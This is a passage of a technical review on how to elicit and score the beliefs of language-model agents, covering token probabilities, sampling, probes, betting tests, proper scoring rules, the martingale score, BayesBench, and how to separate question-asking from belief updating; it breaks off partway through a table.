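Answer length also affects the reading, because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer names tend to score lower. Suppose the model gives "owl" a probability of 0.2 as a single token. For "great white shark", it gives "great" 0.1, then "white" 0.9 and "shark" 0.95, which multiply to about 0.09. A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This leaves the owl at 0.2 but raises the shark to 0.44, only because the end of its name is easy to predict.

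For yes-or-no questions, Pal and colleagues avoid the length problem by making the model answer with a single letter, T or F, and calculating

confidence = P(T) ÷ (P(T) + P(F))

This discards the probability the model gave to other tokens. If T gets 0.3 and F gets 0.1, the confidence is 75%, even though the model would probably have written something else. In the version where the model must answer at once, it also cannot reason first.

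### Sampling many guesses

A tester without access to token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers from each model with some randomness switched on, and a second model judged how many matched the answer given with the randomness off. They took the share that matched as the model's confidence in that answer. They used this method only for open-weight models because of the cost.

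The result depends on the amount of randomness and on how the judge groups differently worded answers. A more basic problem is that a model giving the penguin 60% and the shark 40% may name the penguin every time, because the penguin is the best single guess. The tester would then record a confidence of 100%.

Sampling can at least show whether a model's answer is stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions and found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. A single answer may therefore not be a reliable guide to what a specially trained agent believes.

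The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers with phrases such as "Are you sure your answer to the initial question is correct?" and checked whether the models stuck more often to the answers they were more confident about. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is +1 if models always stuck more often to answers with higher confidence and −1 if they always stuck to them less often. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 with sampled confidence and −0.89 with token probabilities. Each score comes from only ten groups of answers, so it is fairly noisy. On a set of school mathematics problems, all three models tested with both methods had high correlations under each.

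### Inferring beliefs from choices

A tester can also infer a model's beliefs from its choices. A model that accepts a bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't acts as if the event has a probability of at least 20%. The tester needs only the model's text output, but usually has to collect many choices, because each one shows only whether the believed probability is above or below a threshold.

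A model's choices depend on its preferences as well as its beliefs. It may recommend a test for kidney disease because it assigns the disease a high probability, or because it puts a lot of weight on avoiding a missed case. Stating the payoffs in the prompt removes this ambiguity only if the model chooses according to them.

### Probing internal activations

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some fact from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The tester needs access to those activations and examples with known answers to train the probe on.

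Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as the models played three games with hidden information. The games were a repeated game with two possible actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a form of poker, and a word game called The Chameleon. Just before each action, the probes predicted hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy or card. The researchers also asked the models to state the same facts, and the probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers used a cruder readout.

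A probe may compute the answer itself from information that the model merely stores. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor did little better than chance on harder facts, such as the opponent's type, so the model must have computed part of the answer for these. But it did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent has chosen each action so far.

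Sobotka and colleagues found that in about 95% of the repeated games, choosing the best action given the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play. They conclude that models fail to turn beliefs into actions. But since a simple predictor could get nearly the same strategy from the raw history, the result may only show that the models left useful information unused. The prompt also told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they could not reason in writing.

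Changing the activations tests more directly whether a decoded belief affects behaviour. Sobotka and colleagues shifted them towards a different opponent's strategy. In around 70% of trials, the models' play moved towards what that opponent would have prompted, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the figure was about 50%. So the decoded beliefs influence actions only weakly, and the effect depends on the game.

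### Asking without changing the agent

Reading a belief in the middle of a task can change what the agent does next. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' actions changed a great deal, though their payoffs did not consistently improve. Pal and colleagues found that most models responded to challenges more consistently when they had to state their confidence. An agent that has to rate every diagnosis after each reply may therefore behave differently than it would without that instruction.

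Testers can avoid this by asking in a separate conversation, but the belief they read there may not be the one the agent has formed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each of three domains, and give five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For an agent partway through a task, it therefore seems best to copy the whole conversation, including the reasoning, ask for the belief in the copy, and let the original continue undisturbed.

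### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Pal and colleagues tested this with bets. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of each event, both in words and through the T/F method. The models were then given the market's probability and placed a bet with a limited budget. A model that assigns an event a probability of 60% should bet on it if the market's probability is 45%.

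In every setting, each model bet on the side favoured by its elicited probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. The stronger models did understand the task. When asked to bet on a fair coin at odds that favoured one side, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

Some of the mismatch may come from small changes in the model's estimate, because the betting prompt asks the model to form its own estimate before betting. If it said 47% earlier, now estimates 44%, and the market is at 45%, the bet counts as inconsistent even though the estimate moved only three points. But noise can't explain all of the mismatch, because each model's bets mostly went in the same direction under two different payoff rules. Something fairly stable determined the bets, and the elicited probability did not capture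 it. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistency may come from poor methods of extracting confidence.

Inferring a model's belief from its bets requires assuming that the model is trying to maximise the stated payoff. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For 200 patients per task, with five repetitions, they asked each model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

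If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, the decision should add nothing to it:

P(ill | stated probability, decision) = P(ill | stated probability)

For example, if a model gives several patients the same 30% probability of being ill, but those it diagnoses as ill are ill more often than those it clears, then it used information in its diagnoses that is missing from its stated probability. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the probabilities did not help.

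To measure how much information the stated probability left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the true condition from that probability, then gave it the decision as well. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6% for the other three models. The reduction was largest for heart disease (16%) and smallest for fever (2%).

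A model that states random numbers and makes random decisions would pass this first test, so the second test checks whether decisions follow the stated probability. As that probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues sorted the probabilities into five groups and checked whether there was any set of preferences under which the decisions shifted the right way from each group to the next. They found a clear shift in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with no shift between some groups, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, had a reversal.

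They also prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief. A model that passes may still not hold that belief, since one that skilfully misreported its beliefs could also pass.

Failing the first test is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a single degree of belief about each patient but expresses it a little differently in each conversation. The stated probability and the decision are then two noisy readings of that belief, so the decision will add information about the patient beyond the stated probability, even though both reflect the same belief.

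Smolin and Wilder build this kind of noise into their method. They gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying werewolves in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely the fact was and 13 that called for a decision that depended on it, each in a separate prompt.

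They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. The stated probability varies around z, and the chance of deciding to act rises with it:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

Each decision question has its own α and β. To test the model, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable language models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker language models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them.

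A single stated probability did nearly as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. Smolin and Wilder also found that the most capable models' decisions contained little information about the truth beyond z, with an average relative violation below 5%. This is consistent with noise explaining part of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, although the models, tasks and statistics differ.

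But a stated probability can predict a model's decisions even when the model doesn't act at the threshold the prompt sets. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in three ways. One told the model to act if the probability was at least 20%, another said that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that won 4 points or lost 1. All three imply acting at 20% or above for anyone who maximises the expected payoff. Smolin and Wilder used α and β to calculate the value of z at which each model was equally likely to act or not. Of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models were further off, and often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet.

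This helps explain the betting results. If a model accepts a 4-to-1 bet only when it would state at least 40%, it looks inconsistent every time it states 30% and declines, even though its stated probabilities predict its bets perfectly. The models Pal and colleagues tested were also older, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rose with general capability.

The prompts in their study asked for reasoning before each answer, so a model could have estimated the probability from scratch each time and then applied the rule. Its answers would then agree because its reasoning was similar, even if it held no belief beforehand. The cases were also single decisions, not long conversations. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) provides some evidence from longer tasks, in which models chose a series of experiments and their stated beliefs correlated well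 with their choices.

### What "belief" means here

These results may mean that a model has something that works like a degree of belief, which every method measures with some error. A single hidden number successfully predicted 16 answers, which supports this view, as does the effect of changing activations. If it is right, testers should combine several readings, because the errors will partly cancel out.

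The other view treats the readout as a measurement that need not match any internal state. Zou and colleagues (2026) take this position on the beliefs they elicit during training. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models give in to users' opinions, likewise defines a belief as the probability a model gives when asked, and makes no claim about the model's internal state. This view makes the disagreements between sampling, token probabilities and probes easier to accept, because there is no reason to expect different methods to give the same number.

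Smolin and Wilder take a position somewhere in between. They draw on interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has the belief and is rational. On this account, z can be a belief even if nobody finds it in the activations.

The choice of how to read a belief hardly matters for some purposes. For example, a token probability that rises mainly in games that agents win can be a useful score whether or not it measures a belief. The choice matters much more when a tester wants to explain a failure. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis or may be treating questions as a burden on the patient, and these faults need different remedies. A stated probability of 95% suggests overconfidence only if there is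 evidence that the agent's stated probabilities guide its decisions in that task.

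## How is a belief update scored?

Once testers have measured an agent's belief before and after an answer, they have to decide whether the change was good. If they know the hidden fact, they can check whether the belief moved towards it. If they can apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence, they can measure how far the agent's belief is from the one the rule gives. If they can do neither, they can still check whether the agent's beliefs are consistent with each other.

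### Movement towards the truth

The simplest score is the rise in the probability the agent gives to the true answer. Researchers adapt this score to how the agent states its beliefs. In preference estimation, the agent estimates a list of weights rather than probabilities, so Zou and colleagues (2026) use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They score the change in similarity between the estimate and the user's true weights from before the reply to after it. In MediQ, they score the change in the margin by which the agent's rating of the correct diagnosis exceeds its highest rating of a wrong one.

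Auzina and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio between successive probabilities of the truth:

score = log(new probability ÷ old probability)

In the eight-animal game, three questions that each halve the candidates raise the probability of the true animal from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, then to 1. Scoring each answer by the increase in probability gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last answer gets most of the credit. The base-2 log ratio gives each answer one bit, which makes more sense because each removed half of the candidates. But it also gives 3.3 bits to a belief that rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, even though the agent still thinks the truth is almost impossible. Small errors in measuring such tiny probabilities can therefore dominate the score.

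Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.4, an estimate of 0.2 and 0.1 gets a perfect 1, while the closer estimate of 0.7 and 0.5 gets 0.99. Ignoring size is defensible for choosing films, because doubling all of a user's weights doesn't change which film they prefer. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent knows how strong the preferences are.

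The margin can fall even when an agent updates correctly. Suppose an agent gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.3 and three wrong ones 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A test rules out the two least likely diagnoses, so the agent correctly rescales the others to 0.375 and 0.625. The probability of the correct diagnosis has risen, but the margin has fallen from −0.2 to −0.25.

### Correct updates with bad scores

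All of these scores can penalise a correct update, because true evidence can point the wrong way. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The truth is 0.7, but the coin lands tails. Bayes' rule gives

belief in 0.7 = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

The agent should therefore lower its belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.3. The plain score for this correct update is −0.2, and the log ratio is −0.74 bits. An agent that ignored the flip would score 0 and appear to reason better.

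The same thing can happen when nothing is random. Suppose a user's true weights for two attributes are 0.50 and 0.49, and the agent starts from its usual guess of 0.5 for both. The user truthfully says they prefer the film that is stronger on the first attribute. If every pair of weights between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the correct new averages are 2/3 and 1/3. The cosine similarity with the true weights then falls from almost 1 to 0.95, so the agent's score drops even though it updated correctly on an honest answer.

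For the coin, averaging over many flips solves the problem. Heads comes up 70% of the time and raises the belief in the truth to 0.7, while tails lowers it to 0.3. The average belief after one flip is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, up from 0.5. The average log ratio is 0.12 bits, which is the expected information gain of the flip. An agent that ignores every flip averages zero bits. Movement scores can therefore be informative over many cases, although they still depend on what the agent asked. They are a poor guide to whether any single update was right.

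### Linear scores and overconfidence

Scoring an agent by the probability it gives to the true state also rewards overconfidence, and averaging doesn't fix this. Suppose the evidence justifies 70% confidence in one of two states. If the agent reports 0.7 for that state, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports certainty, it scores 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.70.

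Scoring the rise in probability instead doesn't change the agent's incentive, because its old belief is already fixed when it makes its new report. Scoring the margin also rewards false certainty. With two options, the agent earns an average margin of 0.16 by reporting its true belief and 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an agent maximises its expected score by reporting what it really believes. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to the truth, is proper. For an agent that is rightly sure to degree q and reports r, the expected score is

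q × log r + (1 − q) × log(1 − r)

The slope of this expression is proportional to q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r equals q. Exaggerating raises the score a little when the agent is right and lowers it a lot when the agent is wrong, and an agent that is certain of the wrong state scores minus infinity. The log ratio has the same property for each new report, since it only subtracts the log of the old belief.

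Under logarithmic scoring, an agent does best on average by reporting its true beliefs. A correct update can still get a negative score when the evidence is misleading, as the correct response to tails does at −0.74 bits.

### Counting only the gains

A score can avoid penalizing the correct response to tails by counting only increases in the probability of the truth. In their theory, Zou and colleagues (2026) define an agent's belief-tracking ability as the expected sum of all positive changes in that probability. Auzina and colleagues clip the log ratio at zero in their training reward, so temporary drops in confidence aren't penalized. The agent in the coin example then gets 0 after tails, but an agent that misreads helpful evidence and drops from 0.5 to 0.01 also gets 0.

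Clipping also lets an agent earn credit for the same progress repeatedly. If its belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5, and then to 0.9 again, the two rises of 0.4 give it a score of 0.8. An agent that went straight to 0.9 and stayed there would score 0.4. With log ratios, the scores are 1.70 and 0.85 bits. Without clipping, the falls cancel the repeated rises, so the total depends only on where the belief starts and ends.

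Even a perfect reasoner can get this false credit. If the coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, the correct belief goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5. The positive changes add up to 0.4, although the belief ends where it started.

Clipping also brings back the reward for overconfidence. The table shows the expected scores of the agent that is rightly 70% sure, assuming it started from 0.5.

| Reported probability | Probability of the truth | Log ratio | Log ratio clipped at zero |
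|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.12 bits | 0.34 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.10 bits | 0.59 bits |
| 1 | 0.70 | minus infinity | 0.70 bits |

The log ratio is highest for the honest report because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Clipping removes the penalty for every mistake, so the best report is again certainty. The measure in Zou and colleagues' theory is both linear and clipped, and each property makes certainty the best report.

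A high clipped total isn't evidence that an agent updates its beliefs well. But a poor measure of ability can still be a useful training signal, especially alongside a reward for winning, and Auzina and colleagues found that the clipped version worked better for training than the others they tried.

### Comparing an update with Bayes' rule

If the tester can compute the Bayesian reference, they can give an agent full marks for responding correctly to misleading evidence. The most direct score is the distance between the agent's belief and the reference after each answer, but that distance reflects earlier errors as well as the latest update.

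Suppose an agent starts 90% sure that the coin is the 0.7 coin, while the tester's prior is 50%. The coin lands tails, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to its own belief, which falls to 79%. The reference falls from 50% to 30%. The gap has grown from 40 to 49 percentage points, even though the agent updated correctly.

The update error that Zou and colleagues (2025) define avoids this. It starts the agent and Bayes' rule from the same belief, gives both the same answer, and compares how much probability each then assigns to the truth:

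update error = average of log(Bayesian belief in the truth ÷ agent's belief in the truth)

The average covers the agent's questions and the answers it may receive. An agent that ignores coin flips has an error of −0.74 bits after tails, which makes it look better than Bayes' rule, and 0.49 bits after heads. Because heads is more common, the agent's average error is 0.12 bits, which equals the information it failed to use.

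The tester also has to vary the coin's true bias, because only a test that includes both coins exposes an agent that always favors the same answer. An agent that jumps to 90% confidence in 0.7 after any flip has an average error of −0.73 bits when the true bias is 0.7, which is far better than a perfect reasoner's. When the true bias is 0.3, the same agent's average error is 2.44 bits.

Zou and colleagues use the update error mainly in a theoretical argument. They assume that, once an agent is far enough from the truth, its error grows at least in proportion to the negative logarithm of its belief in the truth. Under some further assumptions, they prove that a badly mistaken agent eventually stops making progress on average, because its update errors outweigh what it could learn from the answers. In preference estimation, the lower bounds they fitted for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5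 models both sloped upwards, which supports the assumption for that task.

### BayesBench

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison with a Bayesian reference. It tests seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, the model estimates an unknown quantity from a series of observations. In the second, it uses such an estimate to predict something else. In the third, it does the same with evidence that is affected by how a person tells their story.

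In the estimation task, the model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The reference treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, so its probability of heads on the next flip is

(1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

After eight heads in ten flips, for example, the target probability of heads is 9/12, or 0.75. The score is the absolute difference between this target and the model's probability of heads, which the tester takes from the token probabilities of two answer letters. The tester swaps the letters and averages the results, so that a preference for "A" over "B" cancels out.

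The models usually updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was the most sensitive to this, with an average error of 26.4 percentage points for one flip per message, 15.3 for ten and 18.2 for all 100 in one message.

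Samanta and colleagues interpret the extreme probabilities as over-updating, but the prompt may also explain them. The model must predict the next flip with a single letter. If a coin has landed heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on that letter may be choosing the best answer rather than overstating its belief. Every prompt also includes the running totals of heads and tails, so the task tests a model's ability to use these counts more than its ability to keep track of them.

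The prediction task gives the model 50 film ratings from a user who belongs to one of four types. The model has to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. The score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the reference probabilities. On the scale used here, 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

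| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally closer to the reference on the user's type but further from it on the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models get better at inferring hidden facts without reliably getting better at using them.

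The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. A model that puts all its probability on three stars has picked the most likely rating, but its distance is 60, while an uninformative prediction of 20% for each rating has a distance of only 20. If larger models put more of their probability on their best guess, their distance on ratings will rise even if their guesses improve. In fact, the average error of the predicted rating generally fell or levelled off as the models were given more ratings.

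The reference also has an unfair advantage because it has more information than the models. It uses how often users of each type give the last film each star rating, while the prompt lists only average ratings for the other 50 films. In the main version of the test, labels such as "Feature D" also replace the genres. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and call the reference an upper bound. Telling the models which type they had judged most likely improved predictions modestly for some models and not for others.

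Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, address the problem of decisive models more directly. They compared versions of Gemma 2 9B with an ideal assistant that learns a traveller's preferences over five rounds and recommends one of three flights. The models put more probability on their top choice than the assistant put on its own, so the researchers sharpened the assistant's choice probabilities before measuring their distance from the models'. They also used probes to decode each model's belief about the traveller, and separately measured its distance from the assistant's belief. The distance between beliefs did not predict the distance between choices, so a good score on one can't stand in for the other. The models may have made little use of the decoded beliefs, or the probes may have read them poorly.

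The last BayesBench task has no exact reference, because nobody can calculate how likely a patient is to use a particular sentence. Samanta and colleagues instead check the models against known labels and test whether their judgments change when they shouldn't. In one version, a simulated user describes a conflict from a Reddit forum, and the model judges whether the user was at fault. The user may blame themselves, defend themselves or stay neutral, but the facts are the same, so the verdict should be too. The final verdicts didn't differ significantly between the three styles. But models were more lenient when they talked with the user than when they only received the facts, especially early on.

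In the medical version, patients describe their symptoms accurately, exaggerate them, play them down or insist on their own diagnosis. Midway through the conversation, the best models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true style. Yet even when patients were accurate, models misclassified 54 to 95% of cases labelled "urgent", often as emergencies.

### Coherence without a known truth

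A tester can check whether a change of style alters the verdict without knowing the right verdict. Other tests based on the same idea also need no ground truth or Bayesian reference.

The simplest scores check only the direction of a change in confidence. Supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should not change it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on science, trivia and school mathematics questions with different kinds of evidence. Both models became more confident when they received good evidence. But irrelevant text lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on the science questions from 85% to 71%, and GPT-4o's from 93% to 86%.

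Misleading evidence had a less consistent effect. On the mathematics questions, it raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while the model's accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The confidence was in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. The model may therefore have switched to a wrong answer that the text supported, and did not necessarily become surer of its original one. A cleaner test would fix the claim in advance and ask the model each time how likely it is to be true.

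Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same answer, such as a finding from a reputable source versus one from an anonymous post. Stronger evidence led to higher stated confidence, as it should, but not always to higher accuracy. Tests that check only the direction of a change also can't show whether it was the right size.

### Predicting revisions from the present belief

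A stricter test uses a property that mathematicians call the martingale property: a Bayesian reasoner can't predict the direction in which it will change its mind. In the coin example, the agent expects heads and tails with equal probability before the flip. Heads would take its belief in 0.7 up to 0.7 and tails would take it down to 0.3, and these average to 0.5, its current belief. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. (The average of 0.58 calculated earlier was higher because it assumed that the truth was 0.7, which the tester knew but the agent didn't.)

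*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies this idea to predictions from examples in a prompt. Suppose a model has seen drug trial results for 50 patients. The tester asks it to predict the result for another patient, then has it invent results for several more patients and make the same prediction again. Averaged over many repetitions, the second prediction should match the first, because the invented results contain no new information. If it doesn't, the model has updated on results it made up.

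Falck and colleagues found violations in some settings with models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held when the models generated short runs of data, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. The experiments test coherence on simple synthetic data and don't measure success at a task.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a number and compared it with accuracy. They collected many pairs of beliefs from before and after a step of reasoning and fitted a straight line:

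change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1 and an agent gives one claim a probability of 80% and another 30%, the first belief is expected to rise by 5 percentage points more than the second. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions on whether to accept research papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, under each of three system prompts. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers. In forecasting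 debates, only six of 18 scores were positive, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

He and colleagues checked the Martingale Score against accuracy using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The Brier score is also a proper score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, set-ups with a Martingale Score near 0 tended to have a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score around 0.04 tended to have a higher one. Across set-ups, Martingale Scores further from 0 in either direction went with worse accuracy, including in regressions that controlled for differences such as the model and the prompt.

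This is useful support, but each data point is a whole set-up with more than 100 questions, so the result doesn't show that the score can identify a bad individual update. A correlation across set-ups also can't establish that entrenchment causes the errors, although He and colleagues describe the link as causal. For paper decisions, they report a positive correlation across all set-ups in a figure caption, but they write in the limitations section that the study doesn't demonstrate one in that domain.

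Another check uses the system prompt that told the models to argue only for their existing view. A measure of entrenchment should rise under this prompt, and it did for five of the six models in forecasting with step-by-step reasoning. But for paper decisions it turned negative for three of the six, and these were the only negative scores in the 54 combinations. This may be because a belief already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move further in the same direction.

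The score also may not describe the model's own beliefs. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and, as an independent observer, gave its own probability estimate after every step. Other models and two human raters mostly agreed with its estimates (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88), but a one-sided argument may persuade a reader without changing the belief of the model that wrote it. The study also tested models that reasoned without searching for new evidence, so it doesn't directly test how an agent responds to the answers it gets.

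Even with perfect readings, a positive score doesn't prove that an agent updates badly. Suppose an agent starts out too cautious. Of the claims it gives a 60% probability, 90% are true, and of those it gives 40%, only 10% are. It then receives conclusive evidence about every claim and updates correctly. Its probabilities rise by an average of 30 percentage points in the first group and fall by 30 in the second, which gives a very large Martingale Score of 3. The score is high because the agent's starting beliefs didn't match how often such claims are true.

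A score of zero doesn't prove good updating either, because an agent that never changes its mind scores exactly zero. Errors in the readings of its beliefs can push the score below zero. Suppose this agent's beliefs vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading that is too high will usually be followed by a lower one, so the score comes out at about −0.2. This bias is five times the size of the average effect in forecasting, and large enough to hide real entrenchment. The judge used by He and colleagues rated all the steps of an argument together, which probably made its errors less independent and this bias smaller.

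## How can asking be measured separately from updating?

Most scores for an update also depend on the question that came before it. Suppose two agents play the eight-animal game and both update perfectly. One asks a halving question, and its belief in the truth rises by 1 bit on the log-ratio score. The other asks whether the animal is the penguin, and its belief rises by only 0.54 bits on average. The second agent looks like the worse updater only because it asked a less informative question.

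Bad updating can also lower an agent's score for asking, even when the agent chooses its questions well given what it believes. Suppose an agent asks whether the animal is in one group of four, is told "yes" and wrongly records "no". It then asks whether the animal is in one half of the other group, which would be an ideal question if its belief were correct. But the first reply already ruled out that whole group, so the answer is certain to be "no" and the question is worth zero bits under the Bayesian reference.

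To separate the two, researchers hold one half of the loop fixed and change the other.

### Same questions, different updater

Zou and colleagues (2026) separated asking from updating by replaying the same questions with different updaters. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct asked the questions in two tasks, preference estimation and MediQ. In one condition, the agent updated its own beliefs. In the others, a stronger updater, such as a hand-written rule or a frontier reasoning model, processed the same questions and replies. For each updater, the researchers calculated the correlation between their indicator of question quality and the final reward. In this version of preference estimation, the reward is 1 if the final guess's cosine similarity to the user's true weights exceeds the starting guess's by more than 0.03, and 0 otherwise.

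The correlation was weak when the agent did its own updating and substantially higher when the stronger updaters did it. Since the questions and replies were the same, the difference must come from the updating. An agent that misreads the reply to a good question may fail just as it would have after a useless question, so the reward doesn't show which question was better. Zou and colleagues call this masking. It matters for training because the reward is supposed to teach the agent which questions to ask.

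The correlation can be weak even when a model updates well. If the model can already tell the diagnosis from the opening information, it earns the reward whatever it asks. Comparing the average reward under each updater helps to distinguish this case from poor updating, because a model that misreads replies earns a low average reward, while one that doesn't need them earns a high one.

Replacing the updater in MediQ also changes how much medical knowledge it has. A frontier model may do better because it knows what a laboratory result means, not because it keeps better track of the conversation. This is less of a problem in preference estimation, because the prompt lists every film's scores.

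A replay also can't show what the agent would have asked if it had updated better. In the example of the misrecorded reply, a perfect updater that reads the dialogue afterwards correctly narrows the animals to four, but the second question is still wasted. If the same updater had worked during the game, the agent's second question would have split the right group and left two animals. The replay therefore underestimates the value of better updating in this case.

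### Same dialogue, different answer model

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which they call trace transfer, with 20 Questions. They gave different models the same questions and answers from completed dialogues and asked them to name the hidden target. Stronger models named it more reliably, so some failures came from how a model used the evidence rather than from the questions.

Trace transfer gives the answer model the whole dialogue at once, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep track of what it has learned during the game. An agent might forget an answer on turn six, waste its next two questions, and still name the right target when it rereads the transcript. Giving an agent its own finished dialogues in a fresh conversation would show how often this happens.

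The answer models may also differ in how well they guess. If the dialogue leaves a sofa, an armchair and a footstool possible, a model that has learned which objects people tend to choose has an advantage, even if it interprets the answers no better than the others.

Huang and colleagues also describe four failed games by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that asked fairly informative questions but often missed the target. In one game, the answers pointed to a bear-like animal, but the model went back to candidates that didn't fit. In another, it kept asking about materials and chemistry when it needed to ask about the object's function. A better answer model might find the target in the first game, but probably not in the second, because the dialogue lacks the necessary information. Trace transfer could help tell these two kinds of failure apart.

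Testers can also give the model every missing fact so that it doesn't need to ask. Huang and colleagues did this with their logic problems, and the models then answered correctly. The researchers conclude that models failed the interactive version because they sought information poorly, not because they couldn't reason to the answer.

The results differed in the clinical tasks, which were built from diagnostic decision trees. The table covers only cases with three missing facts in which the agent asked for all three in the right order. In one condition the agents had to rely on their own medical knowledge, and in the other they received all 59 decision trees.

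| Model | Accuracy without the trees | Accuracy with the trees |
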